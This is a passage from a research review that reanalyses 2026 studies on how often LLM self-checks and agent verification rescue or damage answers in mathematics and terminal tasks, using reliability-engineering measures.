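*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) gives real figures of this kind. Its models repeatedly verified and revised their answers, and it groups the results by how the process stopped. Where the model accepted its answer, revision had broken 2.5 per cent of the answers and fixed 6.4 per cent. Where the model reached the limit on the number of rounds, revision had broken 77.4 per cent and fixed 5.4 per cent. The paper uses this grouping to decide when to discard a revision and return to the original answer. But the figures don't show that a higher limit would have prevented the harm, because the revisions themselves determined which answers the model had still not accepted at the limit.

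### Four types of run

We can make all this more exact by asking how each run would end with the check and how it would end without it. There are four combinations, shown here with the numbers from the invented batch:

| Type | Ends without the check | Ends with the check | Started right | Started wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Right | Right | 947 | 5 |
| Rescued | Wrong | Right | 0 | 20 |
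| Damaged | Right | Wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Never right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 25 |

The average effect is the number of rescued runs minus the number of damaged ones, divided by the total. In the table, that is (20 − 2)/1,000. The defender of checks claims that a fair share of the runs in the right column are rescued.

The types are latent, meaning we cannot identify them from a single run. If a run with a check starts wrong and ends right, the check may have rescued it, or it may be one of the five that would have recovered anyway. For the same reason, we cannot tell damaged runs from those that are never right.

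Even a good comparison doesn't always recover the whole table, because among failing runs it gives only the share rescued minus the share damaged. The table has no damaged runs that started wrong, but such runs are possible. A weak check might lead a model to keep a wrong answer it would otherwise have dropped. If this is rare, the difference is close to the rescue rate. Otherwise, it understates how many runs the check saves.

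A run's outcome can also depend on chance. After the same wrong first attempt, a model might reach the right answer in 70 per cent of continuations with a check and 20 per cent without one. Such a run has no single type, so it is better to say that the check raised its chance of ending with the right answer by 50 percentage points. These changes in chance can be averaged across runs in the same way.

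### Finding an error and repairing it

A low rescue rate may mean that the check seldom notices errors, or that the model notices them and fails to put them right. For rescues that depend on noticing the error, we can write:

rescue rate = detection rate × repair rate

The detection rate is the share of failing runs in which the check reports an error. The repair rate is the share of those detected runs that then reach the right answer because of the check. The invented check detects 25 of 50 errors and repairs 20 of the 25, so its rescue rate is 50 per cent × 80 per cent = 40 per cent. The damage rate is similarly the rate of false alarms multiplied by the share of them that spoil the answer. The check raises 4 false alarms in 950 runs, and 2 of the 4 spoil the answer.

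The share of errors corrected is the detection rate multiplied by the repair rate, so improving the higher of the two achieves little. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates these rates for a system that checks a model's claims against reference values. When the system flagged wrong claims and supplied the right values, the model repaired 80 to 97 per cent of them. Detection ranged from 19 to 94 per cent, so at the low end even perfect repair could correct only 19 per cent of the errors. The repair rate was high partly because the model received the right value, which a model checking its own trace does not receive.

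Models can also be weak at correcting errors that have already been found. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of how well models use tools under complicated rules, a separate program detected violations and described them in detail. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only 65 per cent of them, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19 per cent.

Some recoveries involve no detection. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models whether their wrong answers contained an error and, in a separate test, told them to verify and correct the same answers. Claude 3 Haiku identified 15 of its 148 wrong answers as wrong but corrected 43, so at least 28 corrections involved errors it had not identified in the other test. The two tests used different prompts, so the model might have detected some of these errors while correcting them. But it may also have solved the problems again and done better, as Li suggests.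 A full account of the observed rescue rate therefore needs an extra term for errors that are corrected without being detected.

The rescue rate is itself an average over different kinds of error, and it may change as models improve. In Li's tests, DeepSeek-Chat solved 94 per cent of problems at the first attempt and corrected 5 of its 30 errors. GPT-3.5 solved 66 per cent and corrected 45 of its 168 errors. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to correct on a second look. If so, the break-even condition would be harder for a strong model to meet, both because the ratio it needs is higher and because its rescue rate is lower. The evidence is thin, because thirty errors are too few to establish a difference between the models, and the models classified their own mistakes.

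### How engineers judge a standby part

A hospital's emergency generator is rarely needed, so its average contribution to the power supply is tiny and is a poor measure of its value. For such parts, reliability engineers often use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the part doesn't work when it is needed. For a check, a demand is a failing run. If no run recovers unaided, the probability of failure on demand is 1 − r, or 60 per cent for the invented check. That would be far too high for a generator, but a check that uses only a few tokens may still be worth having.

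Another measure is risk achievement worth, which engineers use to assess nuclear plants, for example. It is the risk of a bad outcome without a part divided by the risk with it, so a value of 1 means removing the part makes no difference. In the original invented case, with no unaided recoveries, it is 50/32, or about 1.6, so removing the check would raise the number of wrong answers by more than half.

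If a check corrects a fraction r of wrong first attempts and never spoils a right one, the error rate without the check is 1/(1 − r) times the error rate with it, whatever the accuracy of the first attempts. When r is 40 per cent, this ratio is about 1.7 whether the model gets 50 or 99 per cent of its first attempts right. But the check raises average accuracy by 20 percentage points in the first case and by only 0.4 in the second. The choice of measure could therefore explain much of why checks seem useless in accurate models.

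But a check runs every time, so it can also damage correct answers, much as an automatic shutdown system can stop a healthy plant by false alarm. When this damage is included, the ratio can fall below 1, which means that the model would make fewer errors without the check. For example, the check in the earlier table, which has a damage rate of 5 per cent, would give a model with 95 per cent accuracy a ratio of about 0.65.

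Engineers also worry about common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the main system and its backup. For example, a flood that cuts the power may also disable the backup generator. This risk is especially serious for self-verification because the same model writes both the first attempt and the check. A model that misreads a problem may misread it again when checking, so a rescue rate measured on arithmetic slips could greatly overstate the rate for misreadings.

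## How often checking changes an answer in unaltered runs

The simplest way to study checks is to let a model work as usual, read what it writes and count how often its answer changes. Two studies have done this for mathematics problems, and a third for agents, which are language models that act on a computer by issuing commands and reading the results.

### Eight models on mathematics problems

Kang and colleagues ran eight open models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of problems. Two sets come from AIME, a hard American school competition, and one from the easier AMC. The others are OlympiadBench and MATH500. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so every model attempted each of those problems 32 times. AIME therefore accounts for 56 per cent of each model's 3,427 runs.

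A second language model, the extractor, read each trace and listed every line that contained a candidate answer. A program compared these answers with the known solutions. Four people reviewed 426 of the listed answers, taken from 100 runs, and accepted about 94 per cent of them. They looked only at lines the extractor had listed, so their review could not reveal answers it had missed. If the extractor missed an early wrong answer and found only the later right one, a run in which the reasoning model corrected itself would seem to have been right from the start. Kang and colleagues also tried another extractor and another prompt, and the first answer appeared at about the same points in the traces, which is somewhat reassuring.

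They then sorted each pair of consecutive answers into one of five types. In the hall example, where the right answer is 369, the types would look like this:

| Earlier answer | Next answer | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 369, then 369 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 359, then 359 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | 359, then 369 | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 359, then 349 | Neither |
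| Right | Wrong | 369, then 359 | Neither |

Over 90 per cent of the pairs were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent were corrective.

These percentages make correction look rarer than it is, because they count pairs of answers, not runs. If the run with a slip had stated 359 once and then 369 four times, it would contain one corrective pair and three confirmatory ones. Its pairs would be 75 per cent confirmatory, even though the run ended right only because of a correction. The extractor was also instructed to record an answer each time the model restated it, even if the model was only putting it in a box at the end, so some confirmatory pairs involve no checking.

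Comparing the first and final answers of each run avoids this problem. By that measure, accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of all tokens, although the averages in their appendix work out at 15 to 41 per cent.

### The gain as a share of wrong first answers

A gain of 2 or 3 points could still be large relative to the number of answers that needed correcting. The table below averages the appendix figures over the eight models. The last column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong.

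| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Net gain as a share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| OlympiadBench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| MATH500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

Over all five sets, the net gain is about 11 per cent of the wrong first answers, but results vary widely. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B gave about 39 wrong first answers in 500 runs and 13 wrong final answers, a net gain of two-thirds. On AIME 2024, the same model's net gain was about 2 per cent. In a few cases, the final answers were less accurate than the first. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B fell from 92.8 to 90.7 per cent on AMC, a net loss of about 7 right answers in 332 runs.

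Judged by first-answer accuracy, AMC is almost as easy as MATH500, yet the models corrected only 5 per cent of their wrong answers on it. This doesn't fit a pattern in which models correct easy slips and miss deep mistakes. Part of the explanation may be the form of the answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number, while many answers in MATH500 and OlympiadBench are expressions, which an extractor can more easily garble. If it garbled a right answer the first time the model stated it, the run would look like a correction. Only 9 per cent of first answers on MATH500 were marked wrong, so such errors in 3 or 4 per cent of runs would account for most of the apparent gain. Errors on this scale are quite possible, because the reviewers rejected the form of about 6 per cent of the extracted answers. Nobody has published the breakdown that would settle the question, so the 42 per cent figure remains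 uncertain.

The last column also understates how many answers changed from wrong to right, because it subtracts the right answers that the models spoiled. *REIN* (2026) reports both numbers for a model trained to review its drafts and to abstain when they look unreliable. The model corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones. The net gain of 60 answers is 8 per cent of the wrong drafts, but the model corrected 11 per cent of them.

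### What "confirmatory" includes

Confirmatory pairs include repeated wrong answers as well as right ones, and the mix depends heavily on the model and the problems. A rate of 90 per cent confirmatory pairs could therefore mean that a model had few errors to correct or that it failed to correct them. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 66 per cent of its first answers and 65 per cent of its final answers wrong, so many of its confirmations must have been wrong, unless it kept switching between wrong answers. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-0528 got over 95 per cent of its first answers right, so most of its confirmations were correct.

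Kang and colleagues also report that models reflect more on easier problems. This holds for both the number of times a model states an answer and the share of the trace that follows its first answer. Magistral-Small, for example, stated an answer 9.3 times per run on MATH500 and 3.9 times on AIME 2024, and five of the other seven models also stated more answers on MATH500. But all eight models wrote more tokens after their first answer on each AIME set than on MATH500. Easy problems have short solutions, and a model can go over a short solution several times in fewer words than it needs to go over a long one once. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models misdirect their checking.

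### Checks made during the reasoning

Long and colleagues looked at checks throughout the trace, including those before any candidate answer. They used GPT-5 to go through the traces of four models and mark steps as reflective if the model was explicitly monitoring or revising its own reasoning. In many cases, about a third or more of all steps were reflective. GPT-5 then sorted the reflective steps into rethinks and rechecks, based on the surrounding lines. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40 to 58 per cent of reflective steps, depending on the problem set, and 85 to 95 per cent of the rechecks were confirmatory.

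GPT-5's sorting of the reflective steps seems sound. A human expert labelled 1,000 of them and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7 per cent. Most of the disagreements were over steps that GPT-5 had left unclassified, and only two were over whether a recheck was corrective or confirmatory. The expert labelled 54 of 482 rechecks (11 per cent) as corrective, in line with GPT-5's figures.

GPT-5's instructions defined corrective rechecks much more narrowly than the two labels suggest. The earlier result had to be wrong, and the recheck had to reveal the mistake, replace it with a correct result and introduce no new error. Every other recheck went into the second group, which therefore includes confirmations of right results, missed errors, failed repairs and checks that made things worse.

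Even if every label is right, a high share of confirmations doesn't show that the checks are useless. Suppose a model checks 1,000 intermediate results, of which 50 are wrong, and repairs 40 of the 50. It would still confirm the other 960 results, or 96 per cent. A model whose checks never found an error would confirm 100 per cent, and it would be hard to distinguish the two using this figure alone.

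The corrective share is the share of checked results that were wrong multiplied by the share of those that the check repaired. If 10 per cent of rechecks are corrective, the model may have repaired all of the wrong results when 10 per cent were wrong, or a fifth of them when half were wrong. The counts for rechecks can't distinguish these cases because they don't include how many of the checked results were wrong.

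If 5 to 15 per cent of checks are corrective, at least that share of the checked results were wrong. This share also doesn't seem small when a trace contains many checks. At a rate of one in ten, a trace with 20 checks would contain two corrections on average, though not all would affect the final answer.

The share also depends on how researchers count. Long and colleagues built a second collection of about 10,000 checks for a method that suppresses unnecessary ones. GPT-5 labelled roughly 30 per cent of these checks as necessary, meaning that they found or corrected an error. The problems came from a different source, and GPT-5 judged whole episodes of checking instead of single steps. A check that confirms three lines and corrects a fourth can count as one necessary episode, but judged step by step, it may look mostly confirmatory.

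### Before and after the first answer

In both mathematics studies, around nine in ten checks confirm the earlier work, but the studies count different things, so the similar figures don't necessarily mean they agree. There is some evidence that checks help more before the first answer than after it.

*FoE* (2026) sorts models' responses to their own errors into true corrections, refusals to correct, and fake corrections, in which the model edits the text but goes on reasoning from the original mistake. In the first solution, 67.1 per cent were true corrections and 32.4 per cent were fake. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals together outnumbered true corrections, and in the last solution nearly all were fake. The paper also concludes that reflection corrects only a small part of all the errors in a trace, so 67.1 per cent is not the share of all errors that get corrected.

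*ReasoningFlow* (2026) examines checks that explicitly correct an earlier step. The share of correct steps rose from 64 per cent before the correction to 84 per cent after it. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to support a correct final answer (20 per cent against 5 per cent). Many of the steps that the models "corrected" therefore appear to have been right already. The figures cover only checks that led to a correction, so they exclude errors that the models never noticed.

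If this is right, Kang and colleagues measured checking at the stage where it has the least effect. They count an error that the model repairs before stating any answer as part of a successful first attempt, not as a success of checking. Later checks are also likely to do worse because errors that are easy to spot tend to be gone by the time the model reaches an answer, which leaves the harder ones.

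### Ten agents in a terminal

The results for agents are very different. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each agent attempted every task three times, using the same scaffold, the program that passes commands and results between the model and the computer. The scaffold's standard instructions did not ask the model to verify its work.

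In this setting, the first candidate is the earliest state of the computer in which the agent has finished the whole task, correctly or not. Three language models read each record and voted on which command completed the task. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the task and ran the official grader to see whether the agent was already failing when its checks began. 98 per cent of the attempted replays worked.

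The main weakness is the choice of command. All three judges chose the same command in only 74 per cent of cases, and they were tested on just 20 hand-labelled records. If they tended to choose a command too early, some unfinished drafts would count as wrong first attempts, and the later improvement would look larger than it was.

The agents checked their work after 99.53 per cent of first candidates. On average, their checks exposed an error in 61.43 per cent of the wrong candidates, and the agents then repaired 49.36 per cent of those. Multiplying the two averages gives a rescue rate of about 30 per cent, assuming for now that the checks caused the repairs. Accuracy rose by 25.4 percentage points between the first candidate and the end of the run.

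| Agent | First candidate right | Final result right | Wrong candidates detected | Detected errors repaired | Net gain as a share of wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 27% | 70% | 24% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 57% | 63% | 55% | 37% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49% | 78% | 58% | 71% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 79% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 57% | 61% | 49% | 37% |

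The net gain, at 37 per cent of wrong candidates, is higher than the 30 per cent that the detection and repair rates imply, probably because the judges classified only the first round of checking. An agent that found an error in the second round would count as having missed it, yet its final result could still be right. For GPT-5.5 the difference is large, with a net gain of 58 per cent against an implied 37 per cent. The detection rates therefore measure only the first round, and agents seem to catch a fair number of errors later.

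Stronger agents detected a smaller share of their errors but repaired far more of the ones they detected. This fits Li's suggestion that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which are harder to notice. Luo and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between an agent's repair rate and its final accuracy. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because each repaired run counts towards final accuracy and an agent that is good at solving tasks also tends to be good at fixing its errors.

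When a check reported an error, the candidate was wrong 93 per cent of the time, but when it reported none, the candidate was right only 52 per cent of the time. The second figure is low in large part because the first candidates were often wrong. Suppose a check with the same detection rate, which also passed 90 per cent of right candidates, worked for an agent whose first candidates were right 95 per cent of the time. It would report no error in about 88 per cent of runs, and about 98 per cent of those candidates would be right. Its verdicts would look much like the mostly confirmatory ones in the mathematics studies.

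### Why agents recover more

Part of the difference arises because first attempts fail more often in the terminal, which leaves more to repair. In the mathematics study, about 77 per cent of first answers were right on average, compared with 32 per cent of the agents' first candidates. If the agents had corrected wrong candidates at the mathematics models' net rate of 11 per cent, they would have gained between 7 and 8 points instead of the 25 they did gain.

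Most of the rest probably comes from feedback that the model didn't write itself. In an example from Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. When it ran the proof checker on its full proof, the checker rejected line 13 and printed the two expressions that failed to match. GLM-5.2 saw that it had applied a step in the wrong direction and changed it, and the checker accepted the new version. A model that could only reread its proof might have repeated the reasoning that led to the mistake. The proof checker doesn't rely on the model's reasoning, so a misconception that causes an error in the proof won't also cause the checker to miss it.

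Outside feedback helps only with what the agent decides to test. If the agent has misunderstood the task, it may run a program that does what it intended but not what the task requires, and notice no error. This could be one reason the first round of checks missed almost four in ten wrong candidates.

The two kinds of first attempt also differ in how much checking comes before them. GLM-5.2's first candidate was a file it had never run, and programmers routinely expect such a draft to need fixing. A mathematics model has usually written thousands of tokens, including many checks, before it states an answer. The agents' 25 points therefore include ordinary debugging, while a mathematics model would do most of the equivalent work before its first answer.

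### Training an agent on another model's checks

Luo and colleagues used their findings to train three smaller agents. In their method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, the small agent (the student) works until it has a complete candidate solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over the same computer and checks and repairs the student's work. The researchers keep the runs that end correctly and train the student only on the stronger model's part. More commonly, the stronger model does the whole task, so the student sees how to check the stronger model's work but not how to check its own work, which contains different mistakes.

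The new method raised accuracy on TerminalBench2.1 by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points, and it beat the usual alternative by 4.5 to 8.6 points on matched tasks. The gain after the first candidate rose by an average of 7.2 points across the three agents. The accuracy of the first candidate also rose, by 5.5 points, although the students were trained only on what comes after it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that the training did not target, the usual alternative lowered accuracy by 6 to 26 points, while the new method's effect ranged from a 2.2-point drop to a 4.3-point gain.

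### Tests that agents write for themselves

Software agents often check their repairs by writing small test programs. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined how much these tests matter on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. In ordinary runs, writing tests had little to do with success. GPT-5.2 fixed 71.8 per cent of the faults and wrote new test files for 2.4 per cent, while Kimi K2 Thinking fixed 63.4 per cent and wrote new test files for 97.6 per cent.

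The researchers then changed the instructions, so this part of the study goes beyond unaltered runs. They asked two models to write tests and two others not to:

| Model | New instruction | Fixed before | Fixed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

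None of these differences is statistically significant. The outcome stayed the same in 84 per cent of the cases where a model started or stopped writing tests as asked. Kimi used 49 per cent fewer input tokens without the tests.

These results suggest that the tests don't affect whether a model fixes a fault, but they aren't conclusive. Kimi's results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, and a loss near 6.4 points would matter. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged, but it fixed 27 faults only under the new instruction and another 27 only under the old one. Some of these differences may be due to the tests and some to chance. Chen and colleagues ran each task once under each instruction, so they can't separate the two.

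An agent that writes no new test files can still check its work by running the project's existing tests or trying out a line of code. The experiment therefore measures what new test files add to the other checks, and if the checks overlap, removing one kind will make little difference. This is why the result doesn't contradict the large gains in the terminal study, which counted running a program or inspecting a file as a check.

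The tests may also be weak. In *REAgent* (2026), only 13 per cent of the tests that models wrote without extra guidance were correct, meaning they reproduced the original fault and passed after the official repair. Chen and colleagues found that the test files mostly print values for the model to read and contain far fewer automatic pass-or-fail checks. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests for a fault that it went on to fix, it produced an average of about 20 print statements and 5 automatic checks. The printed values come from outside the model, but the model still has to recognise when one is wrong.

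### What would have happened without the check

None of these counts shows how the same run would have ended if the model had not checked. This is clearest in comparisons of successful and unsuccessful runs. Chen and colleagues found that agents ran their own tests an average of 6.45 times on faults they failed to fix and 4.82 times on those they fixed. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. By one measure, 93 to 96 per cent of correct AIME 2024 traces contained substantial backtracking, compared with nearly all incorrect ones. Revision also continued later in the incorrect traces.

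The difficulty of the problems explains the link between checking and failure in these figures better than harm from checking does. A model that is stuck goes back over its work more often and is also more likely to end up wrong. *The Shape of Overthinking* compares traces at the same relative stage, which rules out length as the only reason wrong traces contain more revision, but this comparison doesn't control for problem difficulty.

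Comparing the first and last answers within a single run avoids comparing easy problems with hard ones, but it still credits the check with recoveries that would have happened without it. A model may also work differently when it can check its answer. An agent that can run its program right away may write a worse first draft than it would with only one attempt, in which case the 25-point gain overstates what the checks add.

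## What happens when checks are removed

Researchers have to remove a run's checks to find out how it would have ended without them. They have cut the trace off at its first answer, told the model mid-trace to stop checking, overwritten single steps, and deleted a sentence and let the model continue from there. If checks act as backups, removing them should lower accuracy on runs where the earlier reasoning failed and change little on other runs. These experiments can therefore test the backup claim only if they include failing runs and report them separately.

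### Stopping at the first answer

Kang and colleagues built a method that ends a model's reasoning as soon as it states an answer. They trained a small language model to read the question and one sentence of the reasoning at a time, and predict whether that sentence contains a candidate answer. When it finds one, the program ends the reasoning and the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, writes its final answer. This shortened the output by 30 per cent on average and lowered average accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent.

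Kang and colleagues publish only overall accuracy, but their figures can be used to focus on the failing runs. The last column below divides the loss in accuracy by the error rate after stopping.

| Problem set | Right normally | Right when stopped | Wrong normally | Wrong when stopped | Loss as a share of wrong answers when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 17.9% | 22.1% | 19% |
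| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 29.2% | 35.0% | 17% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% | 30% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 19.8% | 23.1% | 14% |
| MATH500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 54% |

Stopping lowered the MATH500 score by 3 points, which more than doubled the number of errors. The AMC score also fell by 3 points, but this was a smaller relative increase in errors because the model makes more of them there.

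The last column gives net figures. If p is the share of runs that are right when stopped, dividing the formula for the average effect by the error rate, 1 − p, gives:

loss ÷ error rate when stopped = r − d × p/(1 − p)

The ratio is therefore the rescue rate minus a term for damage. On MATH500, p/(1 − p) is about 17, so if further reasoning makes 1 per cent of right answers wrong, the rescue rate is about 70 per cent instead of 54. Both r and d cover all the reasoning after the stopping point, because the method removes new approaches as well as checks.

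If the detector stops a run too soon, it causes an error in the opposite direction. The detector is given one sentence without the rest of the trace, so in the hall example it might classify "17 × 24 = 408" as an answer and end the run before the model has subtracted the 39 seats. Without the subtraction, the run would end with a wrong answer, and the arithmetic above would count this as a rescue by later reasoning.

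We can look for signs of this by comparing the stopped runs with the first answers that the same model gave in normal runs:

| Problem set | First answer right in normal runs | Right when stopped | Net gain after the first answer, as a share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 77.9% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 65.0% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 90.0% | 14% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 76.9% | 28% |
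| MATH500 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 67% |

If the detector always stopped at the first answer and the model then gave that answer, the first two columns would differ only by chance. On AIME and AMC, however, the stopped runs did worse. On AIME 2024, continuing past the first answer gained only 0.4 points in normal runs, while stopping lowered the score by 4.2 points, so the detector probably cut off some runs before they had an answer. If so, most of the 19 per cent in the earlier table does not reflect rescues.

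On OlympiadBench and MATH500, the stopped runs did better than the first answers. The detector may have missed some first answers and stopped at later ones. Another possibility is that the program that scored the first answers misread some right ones, which would fit the earlier suspicion that garbled expressions exaggerate the gains on these two sets. The model might also correct itself while writing up its final answer, but this seems rare. When Kang and colleagues cut other traces at a chosen candidate to make training data, the final answer differed from that candidate in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases. (They had kept only traces that stated the right answer more than six times, so this is weak evidence about wrong candidates.)

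MATH500 is the only set where both calculations show a net reduction in errors of more than half. Counting each of its 500 questions once, the model got 28 wrong when it was stopped and 13 wrong when it could continue. The difference is only 15 questions, and the published figures have no margins of error. This comparison is still better evidence for rescues than first and final answers alone, because the final answers in both conditions were scored the same way.

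### Allowing more reasoning on some questions

To identify questions that need more reasoning, Kang and colleagues also trained a second small model to predict from the question alone whether the trace would contain a wrong answer followed by a right one. If it predicted such a correction, the program let Qwen3-8B continue to its third candidate answer. Average accuracy rose from 80.9 to 81.8 per cent, and the output was still 24.5 per cent shorter than normal.

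The extra reasoning helped most on MATH500, where it recovered just over half of the lost accuracy and used about a quarter of the saved tokens. On AMC, accuracy fell slightly further, from 90.0 to 89.4 per cent. The average result fits the view that later reasoning helps mainly where first attempts fail. But the second model can identify only questions on which failure is likely. When a model answers the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, the second model can't distinguish the two runs.

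Changing how readily the two small models respond alters the trade-off between output length and accuracy. One setting shortened the output by 12 per cent and lowered accuracy by about 1 point, while another shortened it by 40.7 per cent and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. The second setting removed between three and four times as many tokens but lost about eight times as much accuracy. One can therefore infer little from a modest cut about how much reasoning could safely be removed.

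### Telling the model not to check

Long and colleagues remove checks without ending the trace. A small classifier flags sentences that begin a check as the model writes them. The program then inserts a sentence saying that the result needs no further checking and that the reasoning should move on. The model usually moves on. The program does not suppress new approaches, so this experiment isolates the removal of checks better than early stopping does.

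In one condition, the program suppresses every check it detects. In the other, it first searches the collection of about 10,000 earlier checks that GPT-5 labelled necessary or unnecessary for the 30 whose surrounding text most resembles the current passage. It suppresses the new check only if more than 80 per cent of those 30 were labelled unnecessary. For example, if the model has just differentiated a quadratic, the program looks up how often checks on similar working found a mistake.

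| Model | Accuracy, no suppression | Accuracy, every check suppressed | Accuracy, selective suppression | Tokens saved, every check | Tokens saved, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% | 11.0% | 7.75% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% | 12.7% | 8.9% |

In Long and colleagues' results, selective suppression saved at most 16.8 per cent, for Qwen3-8B on MATH500, where accuracy rose from 95.8 to 97.2 per cent. They credit their selective method with savings of up to 20.3 per cent, but that figure came from suppressing every check.

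Suppressing every check lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and problem set. The combinations share problems, so they aren't 15 independent tests, but such a consistent result is hard to explain if checks do nothing. By the same calculation as before, the average losses equal 7 to 9 per cent of the answers that were wrong under full suppression. For early stopping, the calculation gives 20 per cent, averaged over the five sets.

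Long and colleagues suggest that early stopping does more harm because it also removes new approaches. That may be right, but early stopping also removes far more text, which could by itself explain the greater harm. With both methods, Qwen3-8B lost roughly a tenth of a point for each per cent of tokens removed.

Full suppression also removes checks imperfectly, with errors in both directions. Some checks survive because the program switches its classifier off for three steps after each suppression, to avoid a loop of repeated attempts to check. Any check that starts in that interval goes ahead, which makes checks look less useful than they are. In a failing run, however, the inserted sentence falsely states that a wrong result is fine, which may be worse than having no check and so make checks look more useful than they are. Long and colleagues found that a sentence that firmly closed the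 matter worked better than a bare "No need to check", after which the model often tried again.

### Why some checks can go without a loss

Selective suppression removes many checks and roughly preserves accuracy. This seems to support the view that checks are idle, but we would also expect it if checks are backups and the program can tell where errors are likely. Suppose a model makes 100 checks. Each of the 80 checks in routine working has a 1 per cent chance of finding an error, and each of the 20 in harder working has a 20 per cent chance. Removing the 80 routine checks loses 0.8 corrections on average, whereas removing all 100 loses 4.8. A program could therefore remove four-fifths of the checks and keep five-sixths of the corrections.

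Selective suppression gave higher accuracy than full suppression in all 15 combinations. On average, the checks it left in place added about 270 to 390 tokens per run, and accuracy was 1.6 to 2.3 points higher with them. If no check affected the answer, keeping these should have made no difference to accuracy.

Long and colleagues also varied the threshold for suppressing a new check, which was the share of similar checks that had to be unnecessary. Accuracy rose as this threshold became stricter and levelled off at around 95 per cent, while the program saved fewer tokens. This is also what we would expect if the program first suppresses checks that rarely find anything and does more harm as it starts to suppress useful ones.

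However, the selective program may do better simply because it interrupts the model less often and so inserts fewer misleading assurances. An experimenter could test this by suppressing the same number of checks at random and seeing whether accuracy falls further than when the program chooses them. The published comparison didn't include this condition. It also gives accuracy only for whole problem sets, so we can't tell whether full suppression harmed failing runs, as the backup claim requires, or disturbed sound runs by interrupting them.

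The results at the 80 per cent threshold also show that these checks don't work in isolation. At that setting, the program can suppress a check even if nearly a fifth of similar checks had found an error. It must therefore remove some checks that would have corrected an error, yet average accuracy held up for two of the three models. Perhaps later checks caught many of those errors, or the errors never affected the final answer.

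### Removing the word "wait" and adding it

A simpler intervention is to stop the model from writing words such as "wait", which often introduce a check, by setting their probability to zero as the model writes. But these words are an unreliable sign of a check. In an example from Long and colleagues, "Wait, perhaps triangle ABD is similar to triangle ACB" introduces a new idea, and the check comes a few lines later. Blocking the word would remove new approaches along with checks, so a fall in accuracy would not show which of these the model had needed. The model might also check its work using other words, so unchanged accuracy would not show that it had stopped checking.

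Li and colleagues added a check instead of removing one. After a model had finished its reasoning, they added a line beginning "Wait, let me verify each step" and let it write a correction. They tried this on 40 questions from each set. The average gain ranged from 20 points for Qwen 3.5 9B to 0.7 points for Gemma 3 27B, but the effect varied widely between sets.

The largest gains came where accuracy had been low. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0 to 40 per cent. Since every answer had been wrong before, 40 per cent is also the share of wrong answers that were corrected. But random guessing would get about 25 per cent right, so a score of zero suggests a problem other than faulty reasoning, such as answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Some of the gain may therefore not come from checking.

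The same line lowered accuracy where it had been high. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, Llama went from 35 right answers out of 40 to 26. The added check therefore made at least 9 of the 35 right answers wrong (26 per cent), and as many as 14 (40 per cent) if it also corrected all five answers that had been wrong. As with other prompted reviews, these rates may not hold for checks that a model writes unprompted.

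### Steps written after the answer has settled

Li and colleagues also overwrote steps of the kind they call confabulated and found almost no change in average accuracy. What this tells us about checks depends on how they chose the steps. They estimate from the model's internal activity how much probability it gives to the right answer, and treat the model as settled once this exceeds 0.3. They also record whether the right answer has appeared in the trace so far. Comparing the two gives four cases:

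| Probability of the right answer | Right answer already in the trace | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | No | Mismatch |
| Above 0.3 | Yes | Agreement |
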